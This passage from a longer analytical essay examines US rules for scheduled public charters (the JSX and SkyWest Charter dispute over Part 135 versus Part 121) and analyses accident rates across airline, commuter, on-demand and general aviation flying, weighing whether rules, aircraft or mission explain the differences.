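The current dispute concerns airplanes with 10 to 30 seats, the sizes affected by the 1995 rules. Part 380 of the federal regulations governs public charters, in which an organizer charters an aircraft and sells individual seats to the public. The FAA's definitions exclude these flights from "scheduled operation" even if the organizer publishes a timetable. As The Air Current explains, public charters with up to 30 seats can therefore fly under Part 135, while an airline using the same airplane on a scheduled route must follow Part 121.

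The best-known company using this arrangement is JSX, which flies 30-seat airplanes from private terminals at large airports and from secondary airports, with several flights a day between Burbank and Las Vegas. It has a loyalty program, and its passengers can also earn United Airlines miles, according to The Points Guy's *JSX eyes more turboprops and new mountain routes after strong passenger response*. Regular passengers can probably tell from the separate terminals that JSX is not an ordinary airline, but not which safety rules apply to it.

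In August 2023 the FAA announced that it meant to change the definitions because scheduled public charters had grown quickly and the growth "poses an increased risk to safety if left unchecked" (*Notice of Intent to Consider Revisions to the Regulatory Definitions*, 2023). In June 2024 it went further and said that some services appeared to operate like scheduled airlines under less rigorous rules, and that this was often not clear to passengers (FAA, 2024). The FAA holds the continuum view, but here it was making the one-level argument. At the same time, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker proposed considering a new kind of authority for scheduled flights with 10 to 30 seats, which would add a step to the continuum.

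JSX welcomed the idea of a new authority. SkyWest, a regional airline that wanted to start its own charter business, complained in Travel Weekly's *FAA will craft regulations for public air charters* that data had not driven the decision. Doug Carr of the National Business Aviation Association told the association's magazine (NBAA, 2024) that the whole issue felt like "anti-competitive airline tactics masquerading as safety and security policy".

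SkyWest Charter then became the test case when it applied in July 2022 for authority to sell frequent scheduled service on 30-seat CRJ-200 regional jets under Part 135. Without that authority, Part 135 limited it to fewer than five flights a week on any route. The unions objected, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2025) sets out their arguments and SkyWest's replies.

ALPA called the plan a "subterfuge" to avoid the rules on copilot experience. A charter copilot can start with about 250 flight hours, while airlines normally require 1,500. SkyWest Charter had promised to use two captains with airline transport pilot certificates on every flight, active dispatching, airline rest rules and a safety management system, which is a formal program for finding and reducing risks. Because these promises addressed much of the objection, the unions and two members of Congress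 asked the department to make them binding. SkyWest answered that the FAA's rules already permitted its flights and that it would comply if the rules changed.

ALPA also argued that if one company can fly airline-like schedules at Part 135 cost, Part 121 airlines may have to move some of their own flights to Part 135 to compete. The lower standard would then spread to passengers who now have the higher one. SkyWest thought the union wanted to protect its members from new competitors, and pointed out that ALPA had not objected when another company sought similar authority for airplanes of 13 to 16 seats. ALPA replied that the other company was not replacing Part 121 flights. The Professional Aviation Safety Specialists, which represents FAA inspectors, said the FAA had too few inspectors for such operations and no specific guidance for them.

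The department approved the application on 29 August 2025. It ruled that the case concerned only whether SkyWest Charter was a fit company. It relied on the FAA, which had assigned a dedicated team of inspectors and knew of no reason to refuse. The department did not make the promises binding, and asked only for a report on them after the first year. It noted that no objector had presented empirical data showing that public charters with 30 seats or fewer were unsafe. Kent Jackson, an aviation lawyer, wrote in Aviation Week's *SkyWest Charter Application Served As Battleground* (2025) that the case had at times been a proxy for the wider fight over Part 135.

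The rulemaking has since slowed. On 22 September 2025 the department and the FAA listed the change of definitions among their "long-term" actions, according to the law firm Eckert Seamans' *DOT and FAA Consider Part 380 Definitional Rulemaking* (2025). In February 2026 Representative Timothy Kennedy introduced a bill that would put scheduled public charters with more than nine seats under Part 121 within 90 days of becoming law, whether or not the FAA had written the detailed rules. congress.wiki's *Safe Flights for Passengers and Flight Crews Act* (2026) shows no progress since he introduced it. JSX put its fourth 30-seat turboprop into service at the end of August 2026.

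### Would stricter rules put travelers on the road?

Opponents of the change argue that it could cause more deaths. The Regional Airline Association told the Department of Transportation that when small towns lose flights, more people drive, and that rural roads have a higher death rate than urban ones. In NBAA's *Industry Challenge*, Kyle Wanner, who heads North Dakota's aeronautics commission, said that rural communities were already struggling to keep air service and needed options besides Part 121 airlines.

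The argument holds under some assumptions and fails under others. Call the risk of death on a trip *a* on an airline, *c* on a charter and *d* by car. Stricter rules save *c − a* for each passenger who keeps flying, if they bring charters down to airline risk, and cost *d − c* for each one who drives instead. They cost lives overall if the share of passengers who switch to driving is more than

(c − a) / (d − a)

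Assuming a round figure of one death per 100 million miles, a 300-mile drive carries a risk of 3 deaths per million trips. IATA reports a risk of 0.17 per million flights for airlines in 2025. If charters are twice as risky as airlines, the rules cause more deaths than they prevent once about 6 percent of passengers switch to driving. If charters are ten times as risky, that share has to exceed about 54 percent. The department's order gives neither the relative risk of public charters nor the number of people who would drive.

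The share of passengers who would drive instead probably depends on the route. In a remote town that loses its only flights, many people would drive. Between Burbank and Las Vegas, JSX's customers could fly with an airline. JSX says that more than half of its public charter markets involve airports that the large network airlines do not serve, but some of those airports are near bigger ones.

Both sides ask for data that a small operator cannot supply quickly. A charter company with 50,000 flights a year would take a decade to fly about as much as the jets of Western and Central Africa did, and it could easily fly that much without a fatal accident even at ten times the worldwide risk. Its record of all accidents, fatal or not, would reveal a tenfold difference in risk, but not a twofold one like the difference that prompted the 1994 study. The lack of evidence against public charters is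 therefore weak evidence that they are as safe as airlines.

Accident rates for charter flying as a whole do not settle the matter either. The Wall Street Journal's Andrew Tangel reported in Hindustan Times' *Is Flying Private Less Safe* that charter operators had five times the accident rate of airlines in 2024. But US statistics group most public charters with air ambulances and small cargo airplanes as on-demand flights, so that ratio could be far too high or too low for a 30-seat jet with two experienced captains. Some differences in rules are also shrinking, since most charter companies must have safety management systems by 28 May 2027.

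## How far accident rates differ between types of operation

In the US, general aviation has about a hundred times as many fatal accidents per flight hour as the airlines, and on-demand flying falls in between. Commuter carriers fly so few hours that one year of data isn't enough to tell whether their fatal accident rate is closer to the airlines' or to general aviation's.

The general aviation row in the table below totals ten years of data from the NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports*. The on-demand row totals the same years from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data*, and stops at 2010 because the FAA had no on-demand hours for 2011. The Part 121 row uses NTSB totals from the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). The commuter row covers a single year and comes from the preliminary 2008 edition of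 the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Statistics*.

| Type of operation | Years | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 121 | 2001–2017 | 564 | 23 | about 310 million | 0.181 | 0.006 |
| Part 135 commuter | 2008 | 7 | 0 | 290,400 | 2.41 | 0 |
| Part 135 on-demand | 2001–2010 | 584 | 140 | 33.2 million | 1.76 | 0.42 |
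| General aviation | 2001–2010 | 16,138 | 3,072 | 238.2 million | 6.76 | 1.28 |

The figures in the Part 121 row seem inconsistent. Dividing 23 fatal accidents by 310 million hours gives 0.007 per 100,000 hours, but the NTSB's rate of one fatal accident per 16.3 million hours implies 19 accidents. The other four are almost certainly the airliners that hijackers crashed on 11 September 2001, which the NTSB excludes from its rates as intentional acts.

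The rows also cover different years, which matters because the airlines had most of their fatal accidents early in the period. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, lists no fatal airline accidents in six of the seven years from 2011 to 2017. It is a weak source, but it draws on NTSB data. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Airliners* (2006) also counted two fatal accidents in 2004 and three in 2005. If Voronoi is right, at most 18 of the airlines' 19 fatal accidents fell in 2001–2010, and their rate for that decade was about 0.01 per 100,000 hours. On that figure, the fatal accident rate over the same ten years was about 130 times as high in general aviation as in the airlines, and about 40 times as high in on-demand flying.

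The gap is narrower when nonfatal accidents are included. General aviation had 37 times as many accidents per hour as Part 121, and on-demand flying had ten times as many. Four percent of Part 121 accidents were fatal, compared with 24 percent in on-demand flying and 19 percent in general aviation. Everyone on board survived in 94 percent of Part 121 accidents between 1983 and 2017.

General aviation has improved since that decade. Its fatal accident rate fell from 1.81 in 1992 to 1.17 in 2011, and the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that compiles injury statistics, gives 0.721 for 2024 in *Airplane Crashes*. The FAA's lower estimate of 0.68 is for the fiscal year, which ends in September. The 2024 figure of 0.721 is about 120 times the airlines' 0.006, but the airline figure is an average that goes back to 2001. The airlines' fatal accident rate for 2024 alone was 0.0. Of the 316 people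 who died on board US civil aircraft that year, 300 were in general aviation.

### Differences inside each type

Scheduled airline flights have far fewer accidents per hour than nonscheduled flights under the same Part 121 rules. In 2008 scheduled flights had 0.107 accidents per 100,000 hours and nonscheduled flights had 1.29, about twelve times the scheduled rate. Nonscheduled flights made up 3 percent of Part 121 hours but had 8 of the 28 accidents, including both fatal ones. At the scheduled rate they would be expected to have fewer than one accident, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

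The fatal accident rate for on-demand flying has changed so much that any comparison depends on the years chosen. It was 1.36 per 100,000 hours in 1985 and averaged 0.25 in 2012–2014. It can also change sharply in a single year. On-demand operators had 20 fatal accidents in 2008 and 2 in 2009, with only slightly fewer hours, so the rate fell from 0.59 to 0.07. AVweb's *Accidents Edge Up in 2019* reported that the 2019 rate was the highest since 2008.

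A single on-demand rate covers charter jets, air ambulances, sightseeing helicopters and mail carriers with one airplane. For its *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024), the NTSB reviewed the 576 accidents on Part 135 flights from 2010 to 2022, 116 of them fatal. It wanted to compare accident rates by the operator's certificate, authority and size, but found the data inadequate. The board's database can list air ambulance or sightseeing accidents, but at the time it had no searchable field for the operator's size, so staff had to determine it by reading each accident's file.

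Flight hours were a bigger obstacle, because the FAA doesn't break down Part 135 hours by operator size. About 550 of the 1,850 companies with Part 135 certificates rely on a single pilot or a single captain and face the lightest requirements. These data can't show whether those companies have more accidents per hour than the rest. The NTSB added the missing fields to its database in June 2024. It has also asked the FAA for one unbiased method of measuring activity. A 1972 NTSB study reached much the same conclusion about air taxis.

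The NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats* groups the general aviation aircraft in 2018 accidents by the purpose of the flight. Most were on personal or instructional flights, 50 were spraying crops, 35 were on business flights and four were on executive or corporate flights. These counts can't be converted to accident rates without the hours flown for each purpose.

AOPA's *Overall Accident Data* does give rates, but it divides flying differently, separating commercial from non-commercial flights and airplanes from helicopters. It also includes Part 135 flights, which the NTSB excludes from general aviation. The table gives AOPA's 2023 figures. The rates for non-commercial airplanes are estimates, based on the hours left after subtracting those implied by the other rows from AOPA's total of 28.4 million.

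| Flying in 2023 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial airplanes | 929 | 156 | about 4.3 | about 0.71 |
| Non-commercial helicopters | 70 | 10 | 4.86 | 0.69 |
| Commercial airplanes | 59 | 12 | 1.62 | 0.33 |
| Commercial helicopters | 39 | 8 | 2.66 | 0.55 |
| All of these | 1,097 | 186 | 3.86 | 0.65 |

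Non-commercial helicopters and airplanes had nearly the same fatal accident rate, and the commercial rate was lower for both. But the commercial rows combine Part 135 flights with crop spraying and, for helicopters, carrying loads outside the cabin. AOPA's breakdown implies 55 agricultural accidents, 11 of them fatal, and 35 Part 135 accidents, 8 of them fatal.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association, the trade body for crop-spraying operators, puts agricultural flying at 1.11 million hours in 2023 (*FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released with Hours Flown by Ag*, 2026). That gives about 1.0 fatal accident per 100,000 hours. Subtracting those hours from AOPA's commercial total leaves at most 4.0 million for Part 135, or a rate of at least 0.2. This rough subtraction suggests that "commercial" small-aircraft flying combines two activities whose fatal accident rates may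 differ by a factor of up to five.

Agricultural flying is also a small category, and its fatal accident rate varies a lot from year to year. It had 13 fatal accidents in 2024, or 1.37 per 100,000 hours, and only 4 in 2025. The NAAA's figures for 1999–2024 imply an average of about 0.9. Including nonfatal accidents, the 2024 rate was 5.69.

### European figures

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also reports by type of operation. According to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025), European airlines had three fatal accidents in 2024, with one death in each. EASA's director said the three deaths were the most in European commercial air transport in recent years. Business flights without paying customers, in jets and turboprops above 5,700 kg, had no fatal accidents.

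These counts do not show which kind of flying has the lower fatal accident rate. Airlines fly far more than corporate flight departments, so three fatal accidents among airlines could easily reflect a lower underlying rate than a year with none in business aviation.

### What a year without fatal accidents can show

Neither commuter carriers nor scheduled airlines had a fatal accident in 2008. The airlines flew 18.7 million hours and the commuter carriers 290,400, so the airlines' record is much stronger evidence of a low fatal accident rate.

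Suppose fatal accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true fatal accident rate were above 3/n, a record with no fatal accidents would occur less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit at 95 percent confidence.

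For commuter carriers in 2008, the upper limit is 3 / 290,400, or 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Their year without a fatal accident is therefore consistent with a rate nearly as high as general aviation's 1.21 or as low as the airlines'. The same calculation gives 0.016 for scheduled airlines. Commuter carriers would have to fly 50 million hours without a fatal accident to bring their limit down to 0.006, the airlines' long-run average. That would take about 170 years at their 2008 pace.

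The formula works only if nobody chose the period because it had no accidents. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Fatal Accidents by First Phase of Operation* lists nine accidents from 1998 to 2004, with five in 1999, one in 2000, two in 2001, one in 2003 and none in 1998, 2002 or 2004. If commuter carriers flew as much each year as in 2008, their rate was about 0.44 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, almost the same as the on-demand rate in the first table. With only nine accidents, the true rate could be half or double that. The figures start in 1998 because regulators had moved the larger commuter airplanes to Part 121 in 1997.

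The rate for all accidents, fatal or not, separates the categories sooner. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero* describes a year in which neither Part 121 airlines nor commuter carriers had any deaths. The commuter carriers still had 1.303 accidents per 100,000 hours and the airlines 0.162, an eightfold difference. (Per departure it was 2.3 times, because commuter flights are short.)

A count of zero can be misleading for large operations too. The National Safety Council counted no deaths on scheduled airlines in 2024, and says that the lifetime odds of dying as an aircraft passenger in the US are too small to calculate. But one year of airline flying without a death only shows that the fatal accident rate was probably below about 0.016 per 100,000 hours. That limit is more than twice the average rate for 2001–2017.

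### One rate for all US flying

Calculating a pooled rate for all US civil flying requires hours from the same year for every type of operation. The table below uses 2008 figures, including the bureau's later revision for on-demand flying and the NTSB's later figures for general aviation.

| 2008 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Flight hours | Share of hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
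| Part 121 scheduled | 20 | 0 | 18,730,000 | 40.8% | 0 |
| Part 121 nonscheduled | 8 | 2 | 621,000 | 1.4% | 0.32 |
| Part 135 commuter | 7 | 0 | 290,400 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Part 135 on-demand | 58 | 20 | 3,408,000 | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| General aviation | 1,569 | 276 | 22,805,000 | 49.7% | 1.21 |
| All | 1,662 | 298 | 45,854,400 | 100% | 0.65 |

The pooled fatal accident rate is 0.65 per 100,000 hours, and the rate for all accidents is 3.62. The fatal rate is about 60 times that of the Part 121 airlines as a whole and about half that of general aviation, so it describes neither. General aviation had 93 percent of the fatal accidents, so the pooled fatal rate mostly reflects those accidents, averaged over a total that includes airline hours.

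If the airlines flew half as much and every category's accident rate stayed the same, Part 121 would have 9.7 million hours, 14 accidents and one fatal accident. All categories together would have 297 fatal accidents in 36.2 million hours, so the pooled fatal accident rate would rise from 0.65 to 0.82 per 100,000 hours. The pooled rate for all accidents would rise from 3.62 to 4.55. Both rates would be 26 percent higher, although no type of flight would be more dangerous than before.

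Regulators watching only the pooled rate might conclude that safety had collapsed. To keep that rate at 0.65, general aviation would have to cut its fatal accident rate by 22 percent, a large improvement that the pooled rate would not show. If the airlines doubled their hours instead, the pooled rate would fall to 0.46 even though private flying was just as dangerous as before.

The NTSB has no count of departures for general aviation, so a pooled rate per flight is not possible for the whole country.

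### What 2025 did to the airline record

The tables in the NTSB's *US Civil Aviation Accident Statistics* (2026) end with 2024, but a rough estimate for 2025 is possible. If Part 121 airlines flew about as many hours as in 2008 (19.4 million), the Washington collision of 29 January gives them a rate of 0.005 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. That is up from zero in 2024 and about equal to their average for 2001–2017. The collision should appear only in the airline category, because the NTSB's civil statistics leave out military aircraft such as the helicopter.

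The UPS cargo jet that crashed in Louisville in November was large enough to fall under Part 121 as well. With at least two fatal accidents, the airline rate for 2025 would be about 0.01, the same as the estimate for 2001–2010 and still far below general aviation's rate.

The Flight Safety Foundation opened its report on 2025 with the collision and warned that the industry can no longer assume high reliability just because it achieved it in the past. The accident counts support this warning only weakly. At the 2001–2017 average of about 1.1 fatal accidents a year, two or more would occur in roughly three years out of ten. Two in one year is unusual compared with 2011–2023, when Voronoi's list has nine years without a fatal accident.

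The gap is smaller when measured in deaths per flight hour, because the fatal accident rate counts each crash once however many people it kills. The two airline crashes killed at least 81 people, or about 0.42 per 100,000 airline hours. General aviation had about 1.2 deaths per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2024, based on FAA figures, or about three times the airline rate. These rates are per hour of aircraft time, though, and an airliner carries many more people than a four-seater, so an hour on an airliner was still much safer for each person on board.

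By 13 April 2025, AOPA (2025) had counted 21 percent fewer general aviation accidents, and 21 percent fewer fatal ones, than at the same point in 2024. These are counts for less than four months, so less flying could explain part of the drop.

The NTSB has described the Bering Air flight as both charter and commuter, and the crash's effect on accident rates depends on which description decides its category. If it counts as commuter flying and commuter carriers still fly about 290,000 hours a year, that one accident gives the category a fatal accident rate of 0.34 per 100,000 hours for 2025. If it counts as on-demand (charter) flying, it adds about 0.03 to a rate based on more than three million hours, and the commuter category could have another year with no fatal accidents.

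## What explains the gap: rules, aircraft or mission

Private and charter flights follow looser rules than airline flights, mostly use smaller aircraft, and go to places and through weather that airlines avoid. Any of these differences could produce the large gap in accident rates, and each explanation can be tested, at least roughly, against accident records.

If the rules explain the gap, tightening them should close it even if the flying stays the same. If the aircraft explain it, a given model should have about the same accident rate whoever flies it and for whatever purpose. If the mission explains it, meaning the job a flight has to do and the conditions it has to do it in, landing on short strips, flying low and flying in bad weather should stay dangerous under any rules.

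Rules, aircraft and mission are hard to separate because they usually change together. GAO's *Safety Standards On Small Passenger Aircraft* (1984) noted that a twin-engine airplane with 20 or more seats had to be able to clear the obstacles ahead and land safely after losing an engine at any point during takeoff. The design standards for airplanes with nine or fewer seats did not ensure this. Comparing small and large aircraft in those years therefore also meant comparing rules, and GAO could not link accidents to specific causes.

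### Commuter airlines before 1997

The 30-seat limit for commuter flights under Part 135 did not change between 1980 and 1996, so a change in the commuter accident rate must come from changes within the category. The table shows selected years from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Year | Accidents | Flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Accidents per 100,000 departures |
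|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 38 | 1,176,000 | 3.23 | 0.68 | 2.14 |
| 1985 | 18 | 1,737,000 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1990 | 15 | 2,342,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 1996 | 11 | 2,757,000 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

At the 1980 rate, commuter airlines would have had about 89 accidents in 1996 instead of 11, so chance can't explain the fall in the accident rate. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) credits regulatory revisions and other actions by government and industry, which fits the rules explanation.

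The fleet and the routes were also changing. Dividing the bureau's aircraft-miles by its hours and departures shows that the average speed rose from 163 miles per hour in 1980 to 214 in 1996, and the average flight lengthened from 108 miles to 168. Longer flights alone raise the average speed, but the airlines had probably also bought newer, faster airplanes. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall in accidents came from better rules and how much from better aircraft.

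The fall in the commuter accident rate between 1980 and 1996 limits how much the mission can explain. In 1994 the NTSB suggested two mission-related reasons why commuter airlines still had twice the accident rate of domestic Part 121 airlines. Their airplanes flew lower and could not always climb over severe weather, and many of their airports lacked sophisticated landing aids. Commuter pilots faced both problems in 1980 as well. Unless the mission became much easier after 1980, it can't account for more than the 1996 accident rate, which was about an eighth of the 1980 rate.

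Rules and company practice could also explain some of that remainder. The NTSB visited 21 commuter airlines, and pilots there described turnarounds too short for them to do their ground tasks and check the results. In 15 minutes or less, a crew might have to plan the next leg and oversee baggage and boarding, with no licensed dispatcher checking the fuel, weather, or weight and balance. Many airlines also routinely scheduled shortened rest periods, as little as eight hours, which the rules had meant for unexpected delays.

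Neither the commuter nor the airline accident series covers the larger commuter airplanes both before and after their 1997 move into Part 121, because they entered the airline statistics when they came under the stricter rules. The move would otherwise have been the best test of the rules explanation. The NTSB does say that acting on its commuter recommendations made flying safer.

### One rulebook, different pilots

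Private flying offers the opposite comparison, since the same rules, Part 91, cover a weekend pilot in a four-seater and a professional crew flying executives across an ocean. For each purpose of flight, GAO's *General Aviation Safety* (2012) compared the share of fatal accidents with the share of flight hours among Part 91 airplanes in 1999–2010. Dividing the first share by the second gives a relative rate, where 1 is the group average.

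| Purpose of flight | Share of hours | Share of fatal accidents | Relative fatal accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 40% | 77% | 1.9 |
| Instructional | 18% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Business (people flying themselves to work engagements) | 14% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Corporate (professional pilots flying a company's aircraft) | 14% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Other | 13% | 10% | 0.8 |

Personal flying had about 27 times as many fatal accidents per hour as corporate flying. Because GAO rounded the shares to whole percentages, the true ratio could be as low as 17 or as high as 57. Corporate airplanes had no fatal accidents from 2008 through 2011.

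Rates from NBAA, the business aviation trade association, show the same pattern. Based on NTSB data, NBAA reports that corporate flights, those with two professional pilots, had 0.07 accidents per 100,000 hours in 2010. NBAA (2012) put the rate at about 2 for business flying and more than 12 for personal flying. The corporate rate is below the airlines' long-run average of 0.181, but it amounts to only about two accidents in a year of corporate flying, so it is weak evidence that company jets are safer than airliners.

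Part 91 covers both the safest and the most dangerous of these activities, so it can't explain the difference between them. The rules were not quite identical, however, because Part 91 sets additional equipment and operating requirements for large airplanes and multi-engine turbine airplanes, which include many corporate aircraft. GAO attributes the good corporate record to the pilots' training, experience and regular refresher courses, and to better safety equipment. An NBAA representative told GAO about terrain displays, automatic throttles that help hold airspeed, and fuel gauges built to airliner standards. Airline rules require most of this kind of equipment, and companies buy it voluntarily.

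Corporate flights also have an easier mission. A personal pilot may spend an hour practicing maneuvers and making several takeoffs and landings, while a corporate crew usually takes off once, cruises for most of the trip and lands once.

### One kind of aircraft in different uses

An ideal study would compare the accident rates of one model, such as the Cessna 208B, in scheduled, charter and private service, but such studies are hard to find. The closest evidence compares classes of aircraft and counts against the aircraft explanation.

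Student pilots and private owners mostly fly the same sort of small piston airplane, yet personal flying had about five times the fatal accident rate of instructional flying in GAO's figures. GAO notes that almost 38 percent of instructional accidents were hard landings or losses of control on the ground, which are rarely fatal, and that having an instructor on board to share the work may also help.

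A turbine engine alone doesn't seem to bring an airline-like record. Turbine airplanes had 19 percent of general aviation hours and 6 percent of the fatal accidents, but corporate flying probably supplied most of those hours. If all corporate flights used turbine airplanes, the other turbine flights had about 5 percent of the hours and 5 percent of the fatal accidents. That is the same rate as general aviation on average and about 14 times the corporate rate. The 14 is a rough figure because some companies fly piston airplanes.

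GAO's 1984 figures allow a similar comparison among paying passengers. They put the accident rate of small commuter aircraft at about 7 times that of the larger carriers, and the rate of air taxis at about 18 times. Both groups operated under Part 135, and 90 percent of air taxis had nine or fewer seats, like those commuter aircraft. Similar aircraft under the same Part therefore had about two and a half times the accident rate when they flew on demand. However, the commuter flight hours are uncertain. The NTSB told GAO that GAO's hours were about twice those of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then regulated airline business. GAO replied that its source surveyed every commuter operator and the CAB's did not. Using the CAB's hours would double the commuter figure to about 14 and remove most of the difference.

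Homebuilt airplanes are the strongest evidence for the aircraft explanation. They had 4 percent of the hours and 21 percent of the fatal accidents, a rate nearly six times that of factory-built single-engine piston airplanes. An NTSB study that GAO cites found the first 50 hours especially hard, because the pilot is learning an unfamiliar airplane whose instruments may still need calibrating and whose controls may still need adjusting. The danger therefore comes partly from the airplane and partly from test-flying it without a test pilot's training.

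### Air ambulances, Alaska and sightseeing

The mission explanation is strongest where the customer decides the time and place. An air ambulance helicopter may have to leave at night, in poor weather, to land at a roadside where no pilot has landed before. In Alaska, many villages depend on small airplanes but lack the weather reporting or radio coverage needed for instrument flying, so pilots fly below the clouds, among the mountains.

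Rules can still affect safety within such a mission. According to FAA guidance for inspectors, cited by the NTSB, operators who require a second authorized person to agree before a flight leaves have significantly better safety records than comparable operators who leave the decision to the pilot. The data came from police and air ambulance operators. This comes closest to a comparison that holds the mission constant, although careful operators may be more likely to adopt such a system.

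Since April 2016, a 2014 FAA rule has required air ambulance operators with ten or more helicopters to run an operations control center, a staffed office that monitors flights and weather. Air ambulance helicopters still had 16 accidents in about 1.02 million reported flight hours in 2021 and 2022, or 1.6 per 100,000 hours, nearly nine times the airlines' long-run average. The mission may be hard to make safer, or the rule may have been too weak.

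A helicopter crash near Zaleski, Ohio, in January 2019 supports the second reading. The operator had a control center, as the rule required, but its specialists could not overrule a pilot, and staff routinely skipped the risk assessment form. The pilot who accepted the flight on a colleague's behalf looked at the weather for about 28 seconds. The helicopter flew into cloud or similar conditions and crashed, killing all three people on board.

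The 2016 crash near Togiak, Alaska, shows a limit on what rules can do. The airplane was a Cessna 208B, like Bering Air flight 445, but had two pilots instead of one. The company's agent first recommended instrument flight because of rain and clouds on the route, then agreed to let the crew fly by sight. They hit a mountain that they would have cleared at the altitudes for an instrument flight, and all three people on board died. A rule against visual flight in such weather might have saved them, but more than two thirds of the company's destinations lacked the equipment for instrument flying. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to install more weather and communications equipment in Alaska, which would change the conditions of the mission.

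Air tours around Ketchikan, also in Alaska, come close to a natural experiment. The legal minimum visibility there is two miles when the clouds are below 1,000 feet. After a fatal crash in 2007, one operator set its own minimum of four miles. On 25 June 2015 it canceled its tours because of the weather. According to the NTSB's *Implement Special Federal Aviation Regulation for Air Tours near Ketchikan, Alaska* (2022), another operator took on some of the canceled passengers, and one of its flights hit a mountainside, killing nine people. Both companies had the same mission, region, weather and federal rules, but one had set itself a stricter limit. This is a single day, and the stricter operator could also have been luckier, but a higher minimum does keep airplanes on the ground in poor visibility.

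A voluntary agreement did not make other operators that cautious. In 2009, Ketchikan operators signed a letter that set out standard routes and good practice but no weather minimums. The area had seven air tour airplane accidents from 2007 to 2021, five of them fatal, and 31 people died. The NTSB concluded that the region needs its own binding regulation. It pointed to Hawaii, where the FAA set minimum altitudes for air tours in 1994 and reported in 2003 that the fatality rate had fallen. The FAA later let many Hawaiian operators fly below the 1,500-foot minimum and inspected them in person less often, and a tour helicopter crashed there in December 2019, killing seven.

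### The NTSB's review of 576 accidents

In its review of Part 135 flying, the NTSB sought accident rates by kind of operator and also looked at causes. Its staff read the investigation reports for all 576 accidents (116 fatal and 460 nonfatal), looked for recurring failures, compared each accident with the rules in force, and asked which measures might have prevented it.

The report, published in July 2024, does not divide the 576 accidents by cause. It picks out groups of accidents that illustrate a problem:

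- 12 accidents showed weak control over the decision to fly or poor tracking of flights. All 12 were fatal, and together they killed 45 people and seriously injured 13.
- 5 accidents involved the weight or balance of single-engine airplanes. They killed 11 people, ten of them in one crash, and seriously injured 6. The loading did not cause or contribute to every one of these accidents.
- Other accidents, which overlap with the first two groups, supported the case for formal safety management and for routine monitoring of flight data.

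The first group makes up 10 percent of the fatal accidents, but it is a set of chosen examples. Dispatch failures may have contributed to many more, and a certificated dispatcher might not have prevented all 12. In the 2011 accident at Mosby, Missouri, an air ambulance pilot took off knowing he lacked the required fuel reserve. The company already had a control center staffed by experienced pilots who could have advised him, but nobody called it, and four people died when the helicopter ran out of fuel.

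Seven of the 12 accidents happened in Alaska and four others were air ambulance flights, the two missions that the NTSB singles out as unusually hazardous. The twelfth was a cargo flight that crashed before dawn while the person tracking it was asleep at home. The best evidence for stricter rules therefore comes from the operations where the mission explanation is also strongest. The two explanations may work together, because someone needs to say no to a flight more often when missions are difficult, and weak rules leave fewer people able to do so.

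The NTSB accepts both explanations. It supports one level of safety, but its report states that the demands of some Part 135 work "may inherently involve unique risks that typically do not exist for Part 121 operations", and that remedies must reduce those risks without stopping operators from providing their services. The NTSB's earlier appeal, *Improve the Safety of Part 135 Aircraft Flight Operations*, put more of the blame on the FAA for not holding charter and air ambulance flights to the same requirements as airlines.

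Studying only accidents can't show whether a factor raises the risk of one, as GAO explains with an example from private flying. About 44 percent of pilots in fatal accidents had fewer than 100 hours in that model of airplane. If 44 percent of all pilots had as little experience, this would not suggest that inexperience raises the risk, and nobody has the figure for pilots who did not crash. Similarly, the NTSB's review can't show how many Part 135 flights without a certificated dispatcher arrived safely.

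### What the FAA did

In three new recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to require certificated dispatchers at all Part 135 operators except those with a single pilot or a single captain, to extend written load records to single-engine aircraft, and to produce better activity data. It also repeated its 2016 call for flight data monitoring, in which a company records its flights and reviews them for deviations from procedure.

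The FAA had already acted on a fourth request, issuing a rule on 26 April 2024 that requires every Part 135 operator to have a safety management system, as Part 121 airlines have had to since 2018. The system must include staff training and checks on whether safety measures work. The rule exempts certain single-pilot operators from requirements that make no sense for one person, such as some on internal communication. In May 2024 the FAA added guidance with examples for small companies, and the NTSB closed its recommendation as satisfied.

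To support the rule, the FAA listed 35 accidents from 2015 to 2019 that caused deaths or serious injuries and that it judged a safety management system could have mitigated. Its analysts knew how each flight ended, so the list shows that the rule addresses real problems but not how many accidents it will prevent. Operators have until May 2027 to comply, so it is too early to test the rule against accident rates.

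The FAA had long resisted the other measures, mostly because of cost. In 2010 it estimated that load records for single-engine aircraft would cost $82 million over ten years and yield about $20 million in benefits, based on seven accidents that had killed 11 people. The NTSB's next request, in 2015, followed a crash that killed ten. The FAA put the cost of flight data monitoring in air ambulances at $20.4 million and counted no measurable benefit. It had also declined several times to set training standards for the people who release Part 135 flights.

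Less than seven months after the NTSB's report, Bering Air flight 445 crashed. The single-engine airplane was overweight and the dispatcher had little formal training, both problems that the new recommendations addressed.

### Why an airline record does not travel with the airplane

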